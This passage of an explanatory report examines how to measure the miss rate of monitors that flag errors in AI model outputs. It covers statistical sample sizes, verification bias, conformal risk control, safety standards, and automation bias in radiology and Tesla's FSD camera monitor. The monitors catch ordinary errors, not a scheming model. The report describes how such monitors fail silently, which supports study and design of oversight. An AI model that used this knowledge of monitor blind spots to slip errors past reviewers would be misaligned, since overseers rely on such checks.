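If a monitor's true miss rate were 1%, it would catch *n* independent errors in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Engineers therefore need 299 errors, all of them caught, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. A model that errs on 5% of its outputs makes that many errors in about 6,000 outputs. A model that errs on 0.1% makes that many in about 299,000, and someone has to identify which outputs are wrong.

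A single miss raises the requirement to 473 errors, and two misses raise it to 628. Engineers have to fix the size of the test in advance, because someone who keeps adding errors until the result looks good enough gets several chances to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula for a classifier's error rate that works for any proportion. If a monitor misses *k* of *n* errors, the upper limit *b* on its miss rate is the solution of

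Σⱼ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with *j* running from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* errors out of *n*. At a miss rate of *b*, a result this good would occur only 5% of the time.

When a test contains some misses, as most do, a range is more useful than an upper limit. A monitor that misses 12 of 60 errors has a measured miss rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 32%. Narrowing that interval to 5 points on either side takes about 250 errors, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,500. The detector that missed none of 20 false statements in peer reviews could have a true miss rate of up to 14%. The five models that checked brain scans missed 138 of 592 errors, which puts their miss rate between 20% and 27%.

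These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a camera system overlooks the same parked car in ten consecutive frames, that is closer to one error than ten. Suppose a test has 300 such frames, ten for each of 30 cars, and the monitor's verdicts on frames of the same car have a correlation of 0.9. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, the 300 frames provide only about as much information as 33 independent errors.

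### When people check only the alarms

Many organisations find out whether an output was wrong only if the monitor raised an alarm. In the constructed example, they would review 1,250 alarms and find 300 errors. They would not see the 200 errors the monitor missed, so it would appear to have missed none.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical screening programme in which doctors use biopsies to check the results of a scan:

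| | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

An abnormal scan corresponds to an alarm and a cancer to an error. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But doctors took biopsies from three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. If *A* is the number of alarms, *a* the share of checked alarms that were real errors, *S* the number of silent outputs and *s* the share of checked silent outputs that were wrong, then

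miss rate = *Ss* / (*Ss* + *Aa*)

For the screening programme, *Ss* is 400 × 5/40 = 50 and *Aa* is 100 × 50/75 = 67, so the scan misses 43% of cancers.

The correction works only if the choice of which cases to check depends solely on whether the monitor raised an alarm. A random sample of outputs that raised no alarm meets this condition, but user complaints don't, because people complain about the errors they notice.

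Even a random sample can give a misleading miss rate without the correction. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, consider a program that searches health records for patients with a disease. It flags 100 patients and leaves 1,000 unflagged, and researchers check 50 from each group. They find 49 real cases among the flagged patients and 3 among the unflagged. The uncorrected miss rate is 3 of 52, or 6%, while the corrected rate is 38%. The false omission rate, 3 of 50, needs no correction because it concerns only the unflagged patients.

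Bhasin and colleagues report a corrected detection rate of 62% with a 95% interval of 55–68%, which is far too narrow. Their own interval for the silent group implies that between 2% and 16% of the 1,000 patients could have the disease. That uncertainty alone would allow a detection rate from about 38% to 82%.

The same problem affects studies of medical AI, although the AI in them is usually the model and not a monitor. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three programs looked for bleeding inside the skull in 3,902 examinations. All five found none in 3,517, and the researchers adjudicated only the other 385, so a bleed that all five missed could not be counted. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, identifies verification bias as the main limitation. Only seven of the studies used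 a cancer registry to follow up women with negative results.

Finding no errors among silent outputs can also sound better than it is. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* discusses a program for assessing skin lesions. Evaluators found no cancers among 1,783 patients the program had judged fit for discharge. If they checked them all properly, the false omission rate is probably below 0.17%. But 1,783 is the wrong sample size for the miss rate, which depends on how many cancers the program caught. The program also never assessed about a quarter of the 14,500 cases, and excluding difficult lesions would make it look better.

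Checking unflagged cases with a weaker method causes a related bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a lung-scan study in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test for a blood clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up. A language-model monitor would have the same problem if experts checked the answers it flagged and a weaker model checked the rest. Any error that the weaker model overlooked would count as a correct answer.

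In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development, and few of them covered live monitoring. In one study, consultants gave cases a second reading to look for misses, and the team tracked patients who came back.

### Sampling the silent outputs

Suppose engineers in the constructed example label all 1,250 alarms and a random 175 of the 8,750 outputs that raised no alarm. They find 300 errors among the alarms and 4 in the sample. Each sampled output represents 50 that raised no alarm, so they estimate that the monitor missed 200 of 500 errors, a miss rate of 40%.

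The estimate is correct here, but the engineers can't tell that from their sample. With 4 errors in 175 outputs, the 95% interval for the false omission rate runs from about 0.6% to 5.7%, which corresponds to between 55 and 503 misses and a miss rate between roughly 15% and 63%. One more error in the sample would have raised the estimated miss rate to 45%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 33%.

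Cronin and Vickers warn that standard corrections are inadequate when few misses are known. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test whose corrected detection rate was 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening programmes with 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had their results verified. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86.

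Labelling every alarm makes sense if a person reviews the alarms anyway. Otherwise it is a poor use of effort, because most of the uncertainty is about the outputs that raised no alarm. The same 1,425 labels, applied to a random sample of all 10,000 outputs, would cover about 71 errors and give an interval of roughly 28% to 52% for the miss rate.

Engineers can also narrow the interval by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose a second model, too slow to use as a monitor, marks 750 of the silent outputs as doubtful. The engineers label half of these and a sixteenth of the rest:

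| | Silent outputs | Labelled | Errors found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 750 | 375 | 76 | 2 | 152 |
| Others | 8,000 | 500 | 3 | 16 | 48 |

The estimate is again 200 misses, and the interval for the miss rate is roughly 34% to 50%. With 875 labels spread evenly over the silent outputs, the interval would be about 29% to 51%. The upper end hardly changes because it depends mostly on three errors that are each counted 16 times in the estimate. Unequal sampling helps more if the second model puts nearly all the misses in the doubtful group and the engineers still label enough of the other outputs to confirm that it has.

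Establishing a miss rate requires giving every output the monitor didn't flag a known, nonzero chance of being selected for review. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* proposes that doctors review borderline images among those an AI system has cleared. This could protect some patients, but it can't establish a miss rate, because images the system cleared with high confidence would never enter the sample.

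Labelling mistakes also matter, because correct outputs far outnumber misses in the silent group. If labellers wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs, labelling all 10,000 outputs would produce about 86 false misses and only 10 extra catches, raising the apparent miss rate from 40% to 48%. Getting a second opinion on each apparent miss would remove most of the false misses and would take little extra work.

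### Ways to get more errors

If natural errors are rare, engineers can create some. They can inject faults into a program, blur or darken images, plant false statements in a text, or run the system in a simulator. This is quick, and the errors are already labeled, but it measures the miss rate on created errors, which may differ from the rate on natural ones.

Popov and Strigini explain when such a measurement carries over to real use. Engineers can test a computer's protection against cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles. The faults become more frequent, but there is no reason to expect their kinds to change. The comparison fails if the radiation is so strong that a second fault arrives before the computer has dealt with the first. There is no such argument for mistakes in a program's design, so a checker's chance of catching an injected mistake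 may be unrelated to its chance of catching a real one. They add that even a ranking of products by injected faults may be wrong, since each product has its own real faults.

Errors by a machine learning model are closer to design mistakes than to faults caused by cosmic rays, and errors created for a test may be easier to catch than natural ones. Blur and noise leave traces that an input monitor can detect whether or not the model errs. The runway input monitor, for example, missed no errors under light noise because it rejected nearly everything. A false statement planted in a finished text may clash with the sentences around it, whereas a model that invents a fact usually goes on to write text that fits. Created errors also tend to fall on typical inputs, while natural errors occur mostly on hard ones. Finally, engineers can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of, and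 the monitor's designers often had the same kinds in mind.

Created errors aren't always easier to detect. The same monitor missed most of them under moderate frosted-glass blur. Engineers who want to use a miss rate measured on created errors therefore have to compare it with the rate on at least some natural errors. Popov and Strigini called for such comparisons in 2010, though they accept fault injection as a way to find weaknesses. A monitor that misses obvious created errors needs repair, whatever its exact miss rate.

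Simulation can show the consequences of an error, such as a crash. But it produces errors quickly mainly when the simulated system is poor, like the immature car that crashed every few kilometres. A good system would also need a very long run in a simulator, and the simulator might leave out whatever causes the system's rare failures on real roads.

Another option is to collect natural errors from difficult conditions. Suppose a tenth of a car's images come from night driving, where its detector errs 10% of the time, compared with 1% by day. A random sample of 10,000 images would contain about 190 errors, while 10,000 split equally between day and night would contain about 550. But to represent ordinary driving, each night error has to be weighted by 0.2 and each day error by 1.8. If the monitor misses similar shares of errors in both conditions, the equal split gives a much better estimate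 of the miss rate for night driving alone, but its overall miss rate is only about as precise as one based on 200 errors from ordinary driving.

### Can engineers guarantee a rate?

Engineers can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee, but what it guarantees is often not the miss rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv call their method selection with guaranteed risk. It limits the false omission rate and works as follows:

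1. Sort a set of labelled outputs by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle, count the errors among the accepted outputs, and calculate the upper limit on the false omission rate with the formula given above.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the required confidence to accept more outputs. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat until the search has narrowed to one threshold. Each attempt could succeed by luck, so the method uses a stricter confidence level for each than for the final guarantee.

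Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 to choose thresholds and another 5,000 to test them. The guarantee was to hold with 99.9% confidence. The network erred on about 6.5% of all photographs, which allows an estimate of the miss rate:

| Guaranteed limit on false omission rate | Acceptance rate | False omission rate in test | Approximate miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 0.9% | 11% |
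| 2% | 85% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 3% | 90% | 2.6% | 36% |
| 4% | 93% | 3.8% | 55% |
| 5% | 96% | 4.9% | 72% |
| 6% | 98% | 5.7% | 87% |

Every guarantee held, but in the last row the monitor missed 87% of the errors, and the limit held mainly because the network was accurate to begin with.

Conformal risk control can limit the miss rate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it for any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. The miss rate qualifies, because a stricter monitor never misses an error that a laxer one would catch. Given *n* labelled errors and a target *α*, engineers pick the laxest threshold that satisfies

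(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

For a target of 1%, 99 errors with no misses are enough, compared with the 299 calculated earlier, because the guarantee concerns an average. If many teams each collected 99 errors and set a threshold this way, their miss rates would average at most 1%. About 37% of the teams would still have a miss rate above 1%, and 5% would have one above 3%. A team that needs assurance about its own monitor has to use 299 errors.

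Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on models that outline polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 images to set the threshold and aimed to leave out at most 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the models left out 9.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

The guarantee also averages over kinds of error. If 4% of a model's errors are misread stop signs, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet a 5% target for its miss rate.

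The original method doesn't work for the false omission rate, because that rate can rise when a monitor becomes stricter. This happens if the most confident output is wrong. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to such cases by adding a correction for how much the chosen threshold changes when one example is added or removed. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90% among accepted outputs, accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. A method that offers 90% confidence in each threshold was much more cautious. Angelopoulos estimates the size of the correction by resampling the data, but leaves proving that the estimate is reliable to future work. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for thresholds chosen from a fixed list, provided the sample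 is large enough for the list's length.

All of these guarantees assume that future outputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new errors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the labelled errors are independent of the new ones, a change of source can raise the average miss rate by at most *d*. When *d* is 10%, a guaranteed limit of 5% becomes 15%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require independence, but it adds *d* once for every labelled error. With 299 labelled errors, a *d* of 0.1% raises the limit from 5% to about 35%.

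Engineers rarely know *d*, because estimating it requires labelled errors from the new conditions. They can correct for some changes without new labels. For example, if night images become more common but the model and monitor behave as before on each kind of image, engineers can give the night examples more weight. Retraining the model breaks that condition because it changes which images the model gets wrong.

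### What standards ask for

Functional-safety standards have long put numbers on detection. ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades the coverage of hardware diagnostics as low, medium or high, at 60%, 90% and 99%. Coverage here is the detection rate. To demonstrate each level by testing, with 95% confidence and no misses, engineers would need:

| Class | Miss rate below | Errors needed | Outputs if the model errs on 5% | Outputs if it errs on 0.1% |
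|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 6 | 120 | 6,000 |
| Medium | 10% | 29 | 580 | 29,000 |
| High | 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 299,000 |

The classes are for random hardware faults, such as a memory cell stuck at one value. Engineers know the physical causes of many such faults, so a rating for a memory check can reasonably carry over from one product to another. A rating for a pedestrian detector's monitor can't carry over in this way, because the errors depend on the particular network.

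*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor generated from formal specifications can serve as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262. But verifying the monitor doesn't establish what share of the model's errors break the specification, and that share is needed to calculate coverage.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers risks from inadequate outputs of AI components in vehicles as well as from hardware faults. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. The first edition appeared in December 2024, and ISO has marked it for revision. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes a chapter on safety measures during operation and sections on choosing thresholds, out-of-distribution data and monitoring. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*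 (2025) also lists runtime monitoring of the AI's behaviour and performance among its elements.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption doesn't hold for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Without a target, engineers can measure a miss rate but can't say whether it is low enough.

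The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. It began with guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. The second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dates from March 2024, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third among the agency's plans. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes this as a generic framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

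In a 2026 summary, EASA calls for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, including robustness tests and performance monitoring. For a runway detector that relies on a monitor, the declared domain determines which errors the monitor should be tested on. If that domain includes night landings, a miss rate measured on daylight images isn't enough, no matter how many errors were tested.

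## When does a silent monitor give false reassurance?

A silent monitor gives false reassurance when its silence raises a user's trust in an output by more than it should. This depends on how strong the silence is as evidence and how people interpret it.

### How much silence is worth

Before the monitor runs, the odds that an output is wrong are *e*/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the model's error rate. The monitor stays silent on a share *m* of wrong outputs and a share 1 − *f* of correct ones. By Bayes' rule,

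odds of an error after silence = *e*/(1 − *e*) × *m*/(1 − *f*)

In the constructed example, the odds that an output is wrong start at 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. Silence from the monitor multiplies these odds by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, which gives about 1 to 43. The user's confidence in the output should rise from 95% to 97.7%. The monitor's silence does not justify being 99.9% sure.

The smaller the multiplier *m*/(1 − *f*), the more silence means. The table compares some monitors described earlier with an invented one that raises alarms at random (the multipliers use unrounded rates):

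| Monitor | Silent on wrong outputs | Silent on correct outputs | Multiplier | Chance of error before and after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judging proofs | 6% | 86% | 0.07 | 79% → 22% |
| Five models checking brain scans | 23% | 64% | 0.37 | 20% → 8.5% |
| Constructed example | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 5% → 2.3% |
| Runway model, all three monitors | 52% | 61% | 0.85 | 20% → 18% |
| Runway model, input monitor | 80% | 81% | 0.99 | 20% → 20% |
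| Random alarms on a very accurate model | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.1% → 0.1% |

The random monitor has the lowest false omission rate of the six, with only one error in every 1,000 outputs it passes. The rate is this low only because the model it monitors is rarely wrong. When GPT-5 doesn't flag a proof, that is much stronger evidence that the proof is correct, but its false omission rate is higher because most of the proofs it judged were faulty.

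Silence carries almost no information when the miss rate *m* is close to 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false alarm rate. If *m* is larger than 1 − *f*, an output that passes is more likely to be wrong than one picked at random. This was slightly the case for the runway monitor of internal values under heavy noise.

The multiplier is also an average over outputs. It is 0.7 for the road-sign rule, but a driver who sees "50" on the display learns nothing from the rule's silence, because the rule never flags a 50.

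### When the reviewer does worse than before

Suppose a reviewer checks all 10,000 outputs in the constructed example without a monitor and catches 70% of the 500 errors, missing 150. Engineers then add the monitor, which flags 300 errors, and the reviewer fixes them all. If the reviewer still checks the unflagged outputs and catches 70% of the other 200 errors, only 60 remain. If the reviewer stops checking unflagged outputs, all 200 remain, which is 50 more than before the monitor was added.

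The break-even point is 25%, at which the reviewer catches 50 of the 200. In general, if *r* is the share of errors the reviewer catches unaided and *v* the share caught among those the monitor misses, the monitor reduces the number of errors only if

*v* > 1 − (1 − *r*)/*m*

The model's error rate drops out of this formula. So does the false-alarm rate, although false alarms take up the reviewer's time. The vigilance a reviewer needs on silent outputs is:

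| Monitor's miss rate | Reviewer catches 50% unaided | Reviewer catches 70% unaided | Reviewer catches 90% unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 60% | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 38% | 63% | 88% |

A 0% in the table means that the monitor misses fewer errors than the reviewer would alone, so it does no harm even if the reviewer checks nothing else. Better reviewers have to keep checking. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors unaided must still find three quarters of the errors that the constructed monitor misses to do as well as they would alone.

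A fall from 70% to below 25% is plausible because the errors a monitor misses are often hard for people to catch too, as Fang and colleagues observed with brain scans. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors overall might catch 270 of the 300 that the monitor flags but only 80 of the 200 that it misses. Vigilance on the silent outputs then starts at 40%, and a loss of three eighths brings it down to the break-even point of 25%.

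The formula also assumes that the reviewer fixes every flagged error. A reviewer who dismisses a tenth of the real alarms as false lets 30 flagged errors through and needs a vigilance of 40% to break even. In the case just described, the same dismissal rate leaves no margin, because the reviewer already caught 90% of the flagged errors unaided. The alarms then add nothing, and any loss of vigilance means more missed errors.

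Reviewers can become less vigilant even if they don't especially trust the monitor. In a Diagnostic Imaging (2025) article on AI in mammography, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe says that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rarer. The better a monitor works, the rarer errors become among the outputs it passes.

### Headlines without a warning

The best-known experiments on missing warnings concern fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how readers judge false headlines that carry no warning when other false headlines do. Fact-checkers may have approved an unmarked headline, or they may never have looked at it. The paper's Bayesian model predicts that a reader who allows for both possibilities will trust unmarked headlines more than if no headlines carried warnings.

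In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. About half of them saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. Participants who saw no tags gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Those who saw tags gave the tagged headlines an average of 0.187 and the untagged false ones 0.229. They also rated true headlines higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought those headlines had been checked and verified.

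The second experiment used a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines, and in one group 12 of the false ones had the stamp. The effect was larger this time:

| Headlines | No stamps in use | "FALSE" stamps in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
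| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The participants knew from the instructions that unchecked headlines and headlines found to be true would both appear without a stamp. A later paper on labels for synthetic media, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), likewise notes that the effect persists even when people are told the labelling policy.

These results show that people treat silence as evidence, but they don't show that people give it too much weight. In the second experiment, the stamps caught 12 of 16 false headlines and no true ones, so the multiplier was 0.25. Half of all the headlines were false but only a fifth of the unstamped ones were, so a careful reader should have trusted the unstamped ones a good deal more. The extra trust did harm only when readers gave it to one of the four false headlines the stamps missed.

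The stamps also helped overall. On average, a participant was willing to share 4.8 of the 16 false headlines without stamps and 3.4 with them. If the effects on stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same size, the stamps would do more harm than good when fewer than about 32% of the false headlines were stamped. In practice, the effect on unstamped headlines should shrink as stamps become rarer, because a missing stamp then means less.

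### Labels for AI-made content

People may also take labels on AI-generated content as evidence about something the labels do not measure. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. The labels indicated only that an image was AI-generated, but they made people less likely to believe the claim beside it, whether true or false. Labelling also made people more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images. A check that a chatbot's citations exist could mislead in the same way, if readers take the absence of a warning as a sign that the argument is sound.

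There is less evidence for text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people rate a text as less accurate. It raises the possibility that unlabeled false text gains trust, but did not measure this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* cites an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing, so the effect of a label depends on what readers believe about the other items.

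None of these experiments used language-model answers with the doubtful words highlighted. Such answers have a visible warning on some items and none on the rest, the two features that produced the effect. The multiplier for the better of Obeso and colleagues' two probes is 0.31 on long factual answers, so a reader should trust an unhighlighted name or date more than before. How much readers' trust actually increases is an open question.

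### Radiologists and the cancers AI misses

Medical studies test vigilance more directly. The AI tools in these studies look for disease rather than judge another model's output, but the clinician using them is in the same position as the reviewer above. If the tool marks nothing, either there is no disease to find or the tool has missed it.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first assessed mammograms unaided, then again with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the full study, the second round came six weeks later and the analysis covered 60 cases. The tool correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14 others, raised false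 alarms on 14 healthy women and correctly left six cases unmarked.

On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked around less, making 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to explain the whole fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

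By contrast, the readers coped well with false alarms. Of the 14 healthy women whom the tool flagged, they correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the tool. Taib and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to reduce misses first, but without adding prompts, because cases with four or more prompts took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add prompts, so the manufacturer would need a score that better separates cancers from healthy tissue.

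Whether the tool reduced the number of missed cancers depends on how many of the cancers it marked the readers would have found unaided. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. If we assume the readers recalled every woman whose cancer it marked, and treat the medians as averages, they would miss about 21% of all the cancers with the tool. Unaided, they found 71% of the cancers the tool missed. If they found the same share of the marked cancers unaided, they would miss 29% of all the cancers without the tool, so it would help. But marked cancers are probably easier to see, and if readers found more than about 83% of them unaided, the tool would increase the number of missed cancers.

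Neither result would apply directly to a clinic, because the researchers chose an unusually large share of cases in which the tool was wrong. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists other limits that the researchers acknowledge, including that they used only one manufacturer's software and that the readers had limited experience with AI. With more practice, readers could learn where the tool fails, or they could come to rely on it more.

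In a smaller study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with sham AI results. Twelve of the sham results were wrong, including four that called an abnormal X-ray normal. When the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, they missed 33% of these abnormalities if the result was only a verdict, and 21% if it also included a box around suspicious areas. In one version of the experiment, a false "normal" raised their average confidence from 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5. Each of these figures is based on only 24 readings, because six people read four X-rays each.

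Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were always right, which built trust. Of the 40 later suggestions, 12 were wrong, which should have given attentive readers grounds for doubt. Yet when the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These suggestions were explicit ratings, which may influence people more than silence does.

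### When alarms help

Designers of such tools can reply that alarms free attention for the places that need it. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) supports this. In the study, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. According to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, there was no evidence of a change in average reading time, or in sensitivity or specificity taken separately.

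The same shift of attention could explain both this result and that of Taib and colleagues. Looking less at unmarked areas is efficient when the tool has marked the right areas, but it makes readers more likely to miss errors when the tool has not. Which effect is larger depends on how often the tool misses and how much readers gain when it is right.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports both effects in an X-ray reading experiment. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on images where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback improves overall accuracy if the AI is right on more than about 26% of images. For students, who gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold is 42%. Most useful tools are right far more often than that, but they can still do harm on the cases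 they miss, which may be the most serious ones.

Results from screening also differ. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study, published a week after Taib and colleagues' study, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. Based on the break-even formula, one possible reason less specialised readers might benefit more is that they find fewer cancers on their own, so they have fewer to miss when the AI flags nothing.

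People do not always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI than if it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

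### Tesla's camera monitor

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating a monitor that allegedly stayed silent on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to warn the driver when conditions such as glare or dust impair the cameras.

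NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. On March 18, 2026, it moved to a deeper engineering analysis and summarised its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla developed an update to the monitor, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

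The case resembles the fourteen missed frames in the example by Salvi and colleagues, because a warning that comes too late to act on is no better than silence. Investigators found these nine cases because the cars crashed, so we can't calculate a miss rate from them without also knowing how often the monitor gave a timely warning and the driver took over. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

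It is also not certain that silence misled the drivers. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, NHTSA writes that drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. They may have trusted FSD for other reasons. The letter asks Tesla to comment on 15 examples of its public messaging, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

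In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It requests the monitor's counts of true and false positives and negatives, which could be used to calculate a miss rate, and asks about any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including the one about false braking but not the request for the counts. No recall or closing report had appeared by early December 2026.

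### What a system could tell its users

The headline experiments show that users interpret silence even when the designer leaves it unexplained. To test a remedy, Pennycook and colleagues showed a third group "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the true headlines as well as "FALSE" stamps on 12 of the false ones, so that a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked. The implied truth effect disappeared, and this group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all.

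An output monitor cannot simply copy the "TRUE" stamp. Fact-checkers had verified the headlines that carried it, whereas a monitor that misses 40% of errors has no basis for such a stamp, and a green tick would give users false reassurance. But the system can distinguish "checked, no alarm" from "not checked". For example, a flicker rule cannot work on video with two frames per second, and a camera monitor may be unable to recognise certain kinds of glare. In both cases the system should tell the user that the monitor is not working, instead of showing the same blank display as when a working monitor raises no alarm.

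For outputs that the monitor did check, the system could give both the overall chance of error and the chance of error when there was no alarm. In the constructed example, the message might read, "About 5 in 100 of these answers are wrong. Among those with no alarm, about 2 in 100 are." If the system gave only the second number, users might credit the monitor with accuracy that comes from the model. Both numbers have to come from the current version of the model. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its system on data from its own population.

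The message should also name the errors that the monitor cannot catch. If it says "The cited articles exist, but this check does not cover whether they support the answer", readers know what they still need to check. A general warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help them decide this, because it appears on every output regardless of what was checked.

A system can also keep reviewers vigilant by withholding the monitor's result until they have recorded their own judgment. Reviewers then look for errors without knowing whether there was an alarm, and the monitor serves as a second opinion. This gives up any time the alarms might save, so it suits decisions in which missing an error is much worse than spending a few more minutes on review.

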